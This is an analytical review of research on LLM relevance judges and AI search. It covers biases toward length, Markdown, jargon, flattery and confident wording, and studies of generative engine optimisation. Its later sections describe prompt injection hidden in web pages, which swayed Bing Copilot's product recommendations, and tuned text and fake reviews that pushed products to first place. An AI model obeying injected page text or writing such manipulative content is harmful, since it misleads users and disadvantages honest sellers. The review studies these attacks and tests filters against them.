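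The programs succeeded where BM25 failed because they checked for words that an answer would contain, which are often missing from the query. Copying the query into a page would not make it pass the program for the Salvation Army query, but adding a sentence with the right year might, even if the rest of the page were worthless. Agichtein and colleagues warn that someone who read a program could tune a system to its rules, and they leave tests of keyword stuffing to future work.

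## Do length, style and added material change the score?

Copying a query into a page gives the reader no new information, so a judge that raises the score for it is wrong. Changes to length, layout and tone are harder to assess, because extra words may add facts and a list can make instructions easier to follow. A higher score for an altered text is an error only if the change didn't help the reader, and only some of the studies consulted readers.

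### Length

Yu and colleagues used rewritten passages to test how length affects the four small open models in their study. For each query, they took up to 20 passages from each grade a model had given. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a summary of each passage, an expanded version, and versions in the active and passive voice. The researchers kept only the rewrites that Gemini itself judged to preserve the original meaning.

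Summaries lowered the grades from all four models. Expansion raised the grades of weak passages but could lower those of strong ones. The active and passive versions received almost the same grades.

Chance could produce part of the pattern for expansion. Grades can't go below 0 or above 3, so any rewrite that changes them at random will seem to help weak passages and hurt strong ones. A strong passage may also deserve a lower grade after expansion, because TREC's scale gives a 2 to an answer buried in other material. The drop for summaries is more consistent, but a summary may lose the detail that answered the query, and Gemini may not have detected the loss.

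Lower grades for summaries can bring a model's share of 0s closer to that of human assessors. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade either full texts or summaries of about 80 tokens (roughly 60 words). On TREC's 2024 collection, it gave 21% of the full texts and 26% of the summaries a grade of 0, while human assessors gave 37% of the full texts a 0. Its overall agreement with the assessors was the same either way, with a κ of 0.49 when near misses earned partial credit. Llama 3.1 8B was erratic on the 2020 collection, where it gave a grade of 0 to 54% of the full texts, 30% of the 80-token summaries and 63% of the 120-token ones.

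Length has a clearer effect when a judge compares two texts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer answer by a margin of 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o leaned towards the shorter answer by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 12, but with only 50 pairs, those two results could easily be chance. (One passage in the paper claims that all five judges preferred the shorter answers, which contradicts these figures.)

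Soumik also cut 25 answers short, so that the longer answer in each pair was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. Judges that reward padding can therefore still detect missing content.

### Correcting for length

The simplest way to correct for length is to make the texts equally long. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared the summaries. When the judges reached a decision, they chose the longer summary about 74% of the time. The winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

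The researchers then held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model until the length was right. The winners were now about one word longer on average, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

Zarei and colleagues call the original preference a bias, but no humans judged these summaries, and 14 words are enough to add another fact from the article. The experiment shows that length, or something that came with it, determined many of the verdicts, though it can't show that those verdicts were wrong.

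When the judges had to pick a winner between two summaries of equal length, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The summary next to the article usually had the advantage. The judges apparently relied on position when little else distinguished the summaries.

Researchers can also correct for length after the judging. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes how this works in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares chatbots' answers. Researchers use a statistical model to predict the judge's choices from several factors, including the difference in length, and then remove the length term. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons (odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5), and its extra length alone would make it win 58% against an equally good rival (odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38). Dividing 1.5 by 1.38 gives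 odds of 1.09, or a corrected win rate of 52%.

The corrected scores agreed better with a ranking based on people's votes, but the correction gives no credit for length even when the extra words are useful. According to a later analysis that the paper summarises, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The researchers behind that analysis instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that neither has more room for facts.

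### Unrelated sentences

Suppose a page's owner added "Parking at the garden centre is free on Sundays" to the start of the correct passage about cooking chicken to 74 °C. The passage would still contain the answer, but the owner would also be using it to deliver an unrelated message.

Tamber and Lin tested this by adding random sentences from a large collection of web text to relevant passages. Some were the passages GPT-4o had scored highest for each query, and others were passages that GPT-4o had written to answer the query perfectly. GPT-4o then graded the altered texts:

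| Passage | Where the sentence went | Graded 3 | Graded 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the collection | Start | 53% | 98% |
| From the collection | Middle | 32% | 95% |
| From the collection | End | 31% | 96% |
| Written by GPT-4o, about 50 words | Start | 93% | 99.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o, about 100 words | Start | 99% | 99.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o, about 200 words | Start | 100% | 100% |

The paper counts every 2 and 3 as a successful attack, but a 2 is the right grade for most of these texts. A 3 is harder to defend, because a passage that opens with a sentence about parking arrangements isn't dedicated to cooking chicken. If every 3 is an error, GPT-4o was wrong about half the time on the real passages when the added sentence came first, and nearly always on the passages it had written. A person might still give a 3 to a 200-word passage with one irrelevant sentence, but no human assessors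 graded the altered texts.

GPT-4o's errors don't follow an obvious logic. It most often missed a stray sentence when the sentence came at the start, where it is most conspicuous. Adding a second stray sentence slightly raised the share of 3s, from 53% to 56%.

Length alone can't explain why the generated passages scored so high. The shortest were about 50 words, while passages in the collection average 58, yet GPT-4o gave a 3 to far more of the generated passages. Tamber and Lin suggest that coherence matters more than length. GPT-4o may also have scored the passages higher because it wrote them. Llama 3.1 8B gave 95% of the same 50-word passages at least a 2, but only 1% a 3.

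The content of the added sentence made some difference. With machine-generated sentences that other models or people had labelled as hateful, GPT-4o scored 41% of the texts at 3, compared with 63% for random sentences of similar length. It scored 96% of the texts with hateful sentences at 2 or higher. These scores may be correct as relevance labels, but they are a poor reason to show someone the page, so a search engine that selects pages by them needs a separate check on what else the pages contain.

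The retriever and reranker, which run earlier in a search system, also ranked many altered passages highly. With a random sentence at the start, the retriever BGE-large placed the passage in its top five in 56% of cases, and the reranker MonoT5-large did so in 42%. With the sentence at the end, the figures rose to 76% and 88%. A writer trying to get an unrelated message past these two models would do better to put it last, though GPT-4o would be more likely to give a 3 if it came first.

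### Style and layout

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the penalty for bad style with the penalty for a false statement. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that scores a chatbot by how often a model judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed rival. They took the answers of a high-scoring chatbot, altered all of them in one way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

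| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, unvaried wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

A chatbot that wins half its comparisons would still win 43.5% of them if every answer contained a factual error, but only 2% if every answer were sarcastic.

The result is striking, but the four changes were not equally easy to notice. Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the false fact was a single change that GPT-4o-mini had to catch without a verified answer to check against. The judge may have missed the error, which is a different fault from detecting it and giving it little weight. The model that shortened the answers was told to keep all the factual claims, but it may have cut useful explanation. Feuer and colleagues also didn't have people judge the altered answers, and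 people might punish an obnoxious tone severely too.

The judges gave each answer an overall score and separate scores for style, correctness and other qualities. Across chatbots, Feuer and colleagues found that the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style decides the overall score, because each judge gave all its scores together. An answer rated highly for other reasons may have received a higher style score as a result.

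Layout is easier to isolate because an editor can add headings and bullet points without changing the facts. Soumik's five judges compared answers in plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the formatted version by a margin of 76 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 72, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, Llama 3.3 70B by 40 and GPT-4o by only 10. Two people judging 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

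A larger test suggests that people like lists more than this. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They tested three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four *reward models*, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists. Lists probably help some texts and not others, so a preference for them is weak evidence that a judge performs badly.

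The results for jargon and vagueness are better evidence. One of the paper's examples pairs a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight with a jargon version, that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs, in which one answer made many general claims and the other a few specific ones. Among the prompted judges, the largest gaps were for vagueness and length. These judges also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

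The preference for vagueness is the most worrying of these for anyone trying to find expert pages. An expert's page is likely to make specific claims, such as where to put the thermometer, and a judge that prefers broad coverage may rank it below a page that mentions many topics without explaining them.

### Confidence and hedging

Experts also admit doubt, and some judges punish them for it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing the facts. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. They accepted this share of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

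| Judge | Plain wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% |

Nine people graded a sample of the same material, and their accuracy was almost the same with hedged wording (87.0%) as with plain or confident wording (87.3%).

Some hedges may have made the answer unclear to the judges. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gave a name, which a strict grader could treat as a refusal. But the human graders evidently handled such phrases, and so did GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they contained hedges, so it was harsher on hedged answers in general.

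Most of the judges preferred plain wording to confident wording, and confident wording to hedged wording. When GPT-4o compared a correct answer with a wrong one, it chose the correct one 93% of the time if both used plain wording, and 88% if only the correct one contained a hedge. Hedges could reverse the preferences of weaker judges. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of a weaker model 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

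This weakness may be fading, since the newer judges that Yin and colleagues tested nearly always preferred a hesitant correct answer to a confident wrong one. But those judges could probably have answered the questions correctly themselves, so hedging may still lower a page's score on subjects where the judge is less accurate.

### Machine-written text

In a 2024 study, Dai and colleagues took two collections of human-written passages and mixed each with versions that the language model Llama 2 had rewritten to say the same thing. Retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher.

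Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this and then asked when the preference appears. All four retrievers in their reproduction had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as useful. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested other retrievers at an earlier stage, before they had seen any such labels. This is how often the top result was a correct passage in its original or its rewritten form:

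| Retriever and collection | Before: original | Before: rewrite | After: original | After: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific claims | 28% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Contriever, general questions | 24% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| E5, scientific claims | 5% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| E5, general questions | 33% | 20% | 26% | 35% |

Before the training, Contriever scored the human originals above the rewrites, and E5's ranking depended on the collection. Afterwards, both models scored the rewrites higher on both collections. The finished E5 had also been trained on labelled data other than MS MARCO, but Xion and Nejdl found results in the same direction when they trained it on MS MARCO alone.

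MS MARCO dates from 2016, before text written by language models was common on the web, so the retrievers must have learned from it to favour some quality that Llama 2's rewrites happen to have, rather than language-model text as such. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) similarly argues that retrievers trained on relevance labels learn to rely on surface features that often accompany relevant passages.

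*Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues more specifically that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is usually lower for machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl tested the idea by measuring perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations, and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance would. This weakens the explanation, and nobody yet knows which quality the retrievers are responding to.

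The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* cites several studies in which they overrated it. Balog and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, found no general preference for it, even when the judge and the writer came from the same model family. Zarei and colleagues tested news summaries with gpt-oss-120b as both a writer and a judge, and it didn't favour its own summaries any more than the other judges did.

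### How training could produce these habits

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their scores, s₁ and s₂:

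P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind their four reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that had learned only this preference would score structured answers 0.64 higher, because the formula converts that difference into a 65.5% chance of being chosen. But a judge picks whichever answer has the higher score, so if two answers were otherwise equal, it would choose the structured one every time, although people had chosen the other about a third of the time.

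Real reward models respond to much more than lists, but this arithmetic may help explain why they exaggerate people's preferences. It can turn a slight preference in the training data into a consistent one in the model. People chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data, and perhaps for other reasons, such as its detail. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the five features they studied, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

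For chatbots used as judges, the explanation is more speculative, because companies rarely publish their preference data. A chatbot that has learned to write long, structured answers may also have learned to rate them highly, but none of these studies tests this. Padding and Markdown had little effect on GPT-4o's judgments in Soumik's tests, which suggests that the bias isn't inevitable. The newest judges in the tests of length and layout date from 2025, so it is also unclear how far the leading models of 2026 share it.

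Retraining provides the best evidence that preference data can shape these habits. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the worse answer also had an unwanted feature, such as extra jargon, so that the feature was no longer associated with the better answer. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a general test of their ability. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, while disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models already favored lists about as much as people did and retraining overcorrected.

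*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found a similar trade-off in a reward model penalised during training for favouring bold text and lists. The penalty greatly reduced the bias, but researchers had to balance its strength against the model's ability to judge answers.

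## Does rewriting a page for AI search engines raise its rank?

A page's owner seldom sees a model judge's grades, but can see whether an AI search engine cites the page, how early, and how much of the answer draws on it. Companies now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) on the premise that restyling a page helps because models favour certain styles when they choose what to cite. In published tests, restyling an ordinary page has mostly done little for its rank, but text tuned to sway a particular model has sometimes moved a product from last place to first.

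### The first reported gains

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *GEO* and ran the first large test. For each query, they took the top five results from Google and had GPT-3.5 write an answer citing them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

They measured the share of the answer's words that were in sentences citing the page, giving less weight to later sentences. With five pages competing, an unedited page got 19.3% on average. These are some of the results:

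| Edit | Share of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Quotations added | 27.2% | +41% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% | +31% |
| Smoother prose | 24.7% | +28% |
| References added | 24.6% | +27% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Query keywords added | 17.7% | −8% |

Quotations also helped on Perplexity, a public AI search engine, where they raised the page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

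The poor result for keywords applies only to pages that the search engine has already found, because this experiment skipped the retrieval stage. Tamber and Lin's tests showed that repeating the query can help a text be retrieved.

Some of the edits changed a page's factual content as well as its style. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs. In another, it credited a figure on Swiss chocolate to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". Aggarwal and colleagues describe such edits as adding no substantial new information, but the 70% increase is a new factual claim, and nothing indicates that the model looked it up. An AI search engine that repeats the figure may be giving its users a made-up statistic.

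### More words or an earlier citation

A page can take up more of an answer without being cited any earlier in it. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 25 words, each citing a different page, and the second cites yours. Your page's share of the answer is 25%. If you add a quotation to your page and the model repeats it, the second sentence might grow to 40 words. Your share would then be 40 words out of 115, or 35%, but your page would still be the second one cited.

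Something like this probably happened in the 2023 test. Adding quotations increased the edited pages' plain share of the words in the answer by 43% and their position-weighted share by 41%. If the pages had moved towards the top of the answer, the weighted share would have grown faster than the plain share.

Word share is still a common measure. For example, *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses it to compare rewriting methods. A page's owner may reasonably want more of the page's content in the answer, but word share does not measure rank.

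In C-SEO Bench, Puerto and colleagues measured rank directly. A page that the model cited fourth before the edit and second afterwards had a gain of 2. They collected over 1,900 queries and about 16,000 documents in six domains. The model recommended the best five items from a list for retail products, video games and books, and wrote an answer with citations for web questions, news and debates.

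Eight of the ten edits came from the 2023 paper. Of the other two, one rewrote the full page, combining several styles and adding structure. The other added a summary for language models at the top of the page. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, read the pages.

With GPT-4o-mini, only three of the 60 combinations of edit and domain in the results (54 according to the paper's text) produced a statistically significant gain. The full rewrite helped retail products, and the summary helped retail products and video games. With Haiku, no edit produced a significant gain in any domain.

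The summary raised retail products by only 0.36 places on average, but the effect varied between products. While 61% didn't move, 26% rose and 13% fell.

Adding statistics lowered pages' rank in two domains. With GPT-4o-mini, pages fell 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates, and the drops with Haiku were almost the same. Puerto and colleagues tested only whether gains were significant, but judging by their published standard deviations, these drops are far too large to be chance. Yet the same edit came second in the 2023 test. Both results can be right, because a model can quote a page at length and still cite it late.

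### The place in the model's input

Puerto and colleagues compared these edits with a change that left the text alone. They moved the document to the front of the list that the model reads:

| Domain | Documents per query | Places gained from a full rewrite | Places gained from being first in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 10 | 0.18 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 10 | 0.13 | 1.89 |
| Books | 9 | 0.11 | 1.60 |
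| Web questions | 5 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| News | 8 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| Debates | 6 | 0.11 | 1.54 |

Being listed first in the input raised a retail product's rank about 15 times as much as the full rewrite did. The benefit shrank quickly down the list. Products listed second rose 1.78 places, those listed third rose 0.67 and those listed fourth rose only 0.06, while those listed tenth fell 0.78.

The paper labels the last column "Best SEO" and concludes that traditional search engine optimisation matters more than rewriting. But the researchers put the page in first place themselves instead of optimising it. A website owner can't do that. The owner has to get the retriever and the reranker to rank the page first, against competitors, and a lot of work may raise it by one place or none. The 2.77 therefore measures the benefit of being first, and the benefit of trying to get there could be far smaller.

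The order of pages in a real search system also carries information, because earlier stages put the most promising pages first. A model that favours pages near the top of its list may be using that information sensibly. In this test, position was unrelated to quality, so favouring the top pages was a bias. Zarei and colleagues found a similar bias when their judges compared summaries of equal length.

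### Ten model families in 2026

In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) tested whether three of the most successful edits from 2023, adding quotations, statistics or references, still work on newer models. They tested six open-weight and four commercial model families, including three GPT-5 models tested in July 2026. None of the edits had a measurable effect on citation in any family.

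Bajemon and Rochet both work for TW3 Partners, whose Citead business is in the GEO market, and their paper also introduces their own scoring method. The company may benefit if people believe that the well-known free techniques have stopped working. However, Bajemon and Rochet released the data needed to reproduce their figures, and their result agrees with most of what Puerto and colleagues found.

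Bajemon and Rochet conclude that the 2023 effects have "expired" because the models changed, but the difference may also come from how the two studies handled length. They compared each edit with neutral filler of the same length, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues compared each edited page with the original. Adding quotations makes a page longer, which gives the model more to draw on, so some of the 2023 gain may have come from the added length rather than from the quotations themselves.

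The study also helps explain why general improvements have so little effect. Suppose two pages compete on ten questions, and the first is the better source for six of them. Any score that ignores the question must rank the same page first every time, so it can be right on six at most. When Bajemon and Rochet predicted the order of citations from the pages' general features, the correlation with the real order was about 0.1. Adding the question raised it to about 0.4. Citation depends heavily on how well a page fits the question, so polishing the prose has little effect because it doesn't change which questions the page can answer.

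### Text tuned to sway the model

Deliberate attempts to manipulate the model have had much larger effects. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, made web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between those cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to the model, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

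Prompt injection can work by harming competitors. When two invented cameras competed, Copilot at first recommended both every time. Once one camera's page contained an injection, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Copilot had already been recommending that camera every time, so its whole advantage came from Copilot recommending the other one less often.

The researchers told Copilot to search their website, so the pages didn't have to rank well first. They reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2024, and the company added protections, so these rates describe an older system.

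Manipulation can work without an instruction. Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside services that a chatbot can call, each with a description written by its provider. Ordinary praise in the description had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals got the chatbot to choose that plugin.

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its method, CORE, adds text to a product's description, checks how the model ranks the product and revises the text until the rank is high enough. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, using 3,000 Amazon products in 15 categories. Each model received a list of ten products, with the product being promoted always last. With the most effective kind of text, that product reached first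 place in 80.3% of tests and the top three in 86.6%.

The successful text looked like a reasoned comparison of the products or a customer review. A language model wrote the reviews, so they would be fake on a real shop's website.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the set-up. Without the added text, the target never reached the top five, so the models were largely copying the order they received. The target started at the bottom, where it could only move up, and the models may have had few firm preferences among the products, which would make their ranking easier to change. CORE also tuned the text on the same query, rivals and model used to test it. A real seller could try likely queries but wouldn't know exactly which nine products would appear beside their own.

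### A comparison under the same conditions

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (It is unrelated to the earlier collection of queries with nearly the same name by Aggarwal and colleagues.) The researchers used 83 lists of up to ten items, mostly products, and made each of the 729 items the target in turn. They shuffled each list into ten different orders and took the target's median rank, so that a lucky position in the list wouldn't make a method look more effective.

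The paper measures the gain as a fraction of the greatest possible move:

gain = (old rank − new rank) / (number of items − 1)

A gain of 0.1 is therefore 0.9 places in a list of ten. Converted in this way, the results for the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, were:

| Method | Places gained (list of ten) | Newly moved to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Added text, revised using the model's rankings | 1.6 | 24% |
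| Full rewrite | 1.1 | 22% |
| Quotations added | 0.9 | 15% |
| Statistics added | 0.8 | 10% |
| Added persuasive text, no revision | 0.5 | 7% |
| Strings computed from the model's weights | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0% to 10% |

The same language model wrote the added text in the first and fifth rows, but it gained three times as many places when it could see how the target model ranked its attempts. Access to the target model's weights helped much less. Attackers with that access had optimised their strings for one prompt, and the strings worked poorly when the prompt changed.

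The full rewrite never queried the target model, yet its results were not statistically significantly worse than those of the best attack. The two methods tied on GPT-4o-mini.

Nimase and colleagues also scored the text from one earlier method twice, first with that method's evaluation script and then with their own. The average gain fell from the equivalent of 2.3 places to less than half a place. The prompt, the format and the shuffling had all changed, so they couldn't tell which change caused the drop. Because switching scripts alone made a fivefold difference, CORE's 80% and the 24% in this table are not comparable.

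An edit can help a page in one part of a search system and hurt it in another. The researchers also tested a conventional reranker, which scores each item separately. Adding quotations raised an item by 0.9 places with Llama but lowered it by 0.9 with the reranker. In an AI search engine that uses that reranker, the quotations could move a page down from the top of the language model's input. Puerto and colleagues found that being near the top helps a page far more than any rewrite.

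There is less evidence for tuned text on informational questions. In *Beyond Keywords*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system of several language models that repeatedly scores an article, suggests changes and edits it. A model judge then rated how far the article dominated the answers to related questions. The original articles averaged 4.9 and the tuned articles 8.8. Adding quotations, the best of the fixed styles, gave an average of 6.0.

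That is a big improvement, but the system had used the same kinds of rating to decide what to change. It succeeded 99% of the time by that measure, and the ratings hardly varied between questions. The articles may really have shaped the answers more, or the system may have learned what gets high ratings from this kind of judge.

### How easily a filter can catch it

Nimase and colleagues had another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, check each description for content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. They also tried a simple filter that looks for promotional phrases such as "top choice", which flagged 6% of the originals too. This is the share of edited descriptions that each one caught:

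| Edit | Caught by the model | Caught by the phrase filter |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics added | 74% | 19% |
| Quotations added | 76% | 40% |
| Full rewrite | 31% | 74% |
| More authoritative tone | 10% | 31% |
| Tuned text written by Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 44% |
| Tuned text written by Qwen 2.5 14B | 22% | 43% |

The model missed many of the edits that produced the gain. When the researchers restored the original text wherever the model had flagged a full rewrite, the rewrites it missed still produced 86% of the total gain. Combining the two filters worked better, but the combination also flagged 10% of the original texts, and the tuned text written by Qwen kept almost half of its effect.

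Even a 6% error rate is a problem when most sellers are honest. If 5 out of 100 descriptions contained tuned text like Qwen's, the model would catch about one of them and wrongly flag about six of the 95 honest ones, so most of the sellers it flagged would be honest.

Filters that flag unnatural writing by its high perplexity do even worse, because the tuned text in this study was more predictable than the original descriptions. Jin and colleagues likewise found that their review-style text had a perplexity of around 30, close to that of ordinary product descriptions, while meaningless strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000.

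Some of the attackers in *GEO-BENCH* tried to avoid promotional wording. For example, the models that wrote the tuned text had instructions not to use it, yet the phrase filter caught over 40% of their texts. But none of the attackers tuned their text against the model that checked it, and attackers who did would probably be harder to catch. The study also didn't ask people to read the descriptions, so we don't know whether a shopper would notice anything odd.

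### When competitors do the same

Most of the gains so far come from editing one page while its rivals stay the same. If the owners of all ten pages in a list adopt a method, their average gain in rank must be zero, because the average rank in a list of ten is always 5.5.

The gain also shrinks before that point, even for a perfect method. Imagine an edit that puts every adopter above every non-adopter. A single adopter moves from an average of 5.5 to first place, a gain of 4.5. Five adopters share the first five places, so their average rank is 3 and their average gain 2.5. With k adopters out of ten, the average gain is:

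(10 − k) / 2

Puerto and colleagues found that the gains from their two best edits fell steadily as more sellers adopted them. The eventual fall to zero follows from how ranks work and would occur with any method, though they present it as a finding about this kind of optimisation.

Individual pages can still gain or lose space in the answer when every page is rewritten. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five Google results for each query, the fifth result's share of the answer rose by 115%, while the first result's share fell by 30%. GEO could help small websites compete, as they argue, but Google may have had good reason to rank some of those pages fifth, and the test didn't measure which pages deserved the space.

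Competition for rank is zero-sum for page owners, but it can help or harm readers overall. If ten sellers all rewrite their pages, their average rank stays the same. The model can give better advice if they all add accurate specifications, but its advice will probably get worse if they all add fake reviews.

With prompt injection, the sellers can all end up worse off as well. Nestaas and colleagues had Bing and Perplexity choose among four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained an injection. Each product got more recommendations if its own page contained one, whatever the other pages did. But when several pages contained injections, every product got fewer recommendations than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. It can happen here because a model can decline to recommend anything, whereas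 a ranking always puts some product first. Claude 3 Opus often declined when several pages contained injections.

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this contest as a repeated game between sellers. In the model, defences that cap the success rate of attacks do little to reduce the incentive to attack. One reason may be that sellers hold back partly for fear of retaliation, and a cap weakens retaliation too.

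### Why the results differ

Restyling usually leaves a passage's facts unchanged. The salmonella passage, for example, would still have no cooking temperature to cite if its owner made it sound more authoritative. Manipulative text differs most clearly in adding something that could change the model's choice, such as an instruction, a claim to be better than competitors or an invented customer's experience. The manipulator can also test the text on the model and try again.

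Knowing which query a page should rank for also helps. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), existing methods assume that the relevant queries are known or can be approximated. That is plausible for a page selling blenders, but a long guide to poultry has to answer hundreds of different questions.

These differences can't explain everything, because the full rewrite did much better in one study than in the other. With GPT-4o-mini, it gained the equivalent of 0.7 places in *GEO-BENCH* and at most 0.18 in C-SEO Bench, although GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting in both. The queries may be the main reason. Nimase and colleagues used only requests like "I am looking for a blender", which every blender in the list satisfies. The retail queries in C-SEO Bench came from Amazon's shopping data and could be more specific. When a request gives a model little reason to prefer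 one item, persuasive wording can affect its choice more. The studies also differed in other ways, including whether the model ranked every item or only recommended five, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

Products seem easier to promote than answers to factual questions, perhaps for much the same reason. All three significant gains in C-SEO Bench were for products, and the strongest results for tuned text come from product lists. Many products can satisfy a shopper's request, whereas a page can answer a question about a treaty's date only if it contains that date.

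The distinction between products and questions may not explain the difference, though. A document picked at random from a list of ten starts in place 5.5 on average, so moving it to the front of the input raises it by 4.5 places. For retail products, this move raised the document 2.77 places in the answer, or about 0.6 for each place moved. Adjusted for list length in the same way, the gain per place was about 0.6 for debates, 0.4 for web questions, video games and books, and 0.2 for news. Debates were as easy to sway as retail products, perhaps because they don't have a settled answer either.

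It is unclear how much the strongest current models share these weaknesses. Nestaas, Jin, Nimase and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier. Bajemon and Rochet included newer models, but they tested only the simple additions from 2023, which are much weaker than text revised using the model's own rankings as feedback.

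## How has manipulation worked on the live web?

Most laboratory tests give the manipulated page directly to the model. On the live web, the page's author has to get it indexed by a search engine and ranked above other pages on the subject, without seeing the queries that the engine sends out.

A bad citation on a public engine can have several causes. Suppose an AI search engine recommends cooking chicken to 50 °C and cites a page with that advice. Correct pages exist, but the retriever may have supplied only the wrong one. On a more obscure subject, there may be no correct page to find. The model misjudged the page only if it relied on that page despite also having a correct one or a clear sign of the error. Public engines show which pages they cite but seldom which ones they retrieved, so outsiders often have to infer the cause.

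### An invented protocol

In October 2026, Search Engine Journal reported on a test from Fudan University in Shanghai (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). In the paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) began in March by putting 120 questions to ten public engines, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI answers and six Chinese services, to find which websites each engine cited most. On average, about eight of an engine's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

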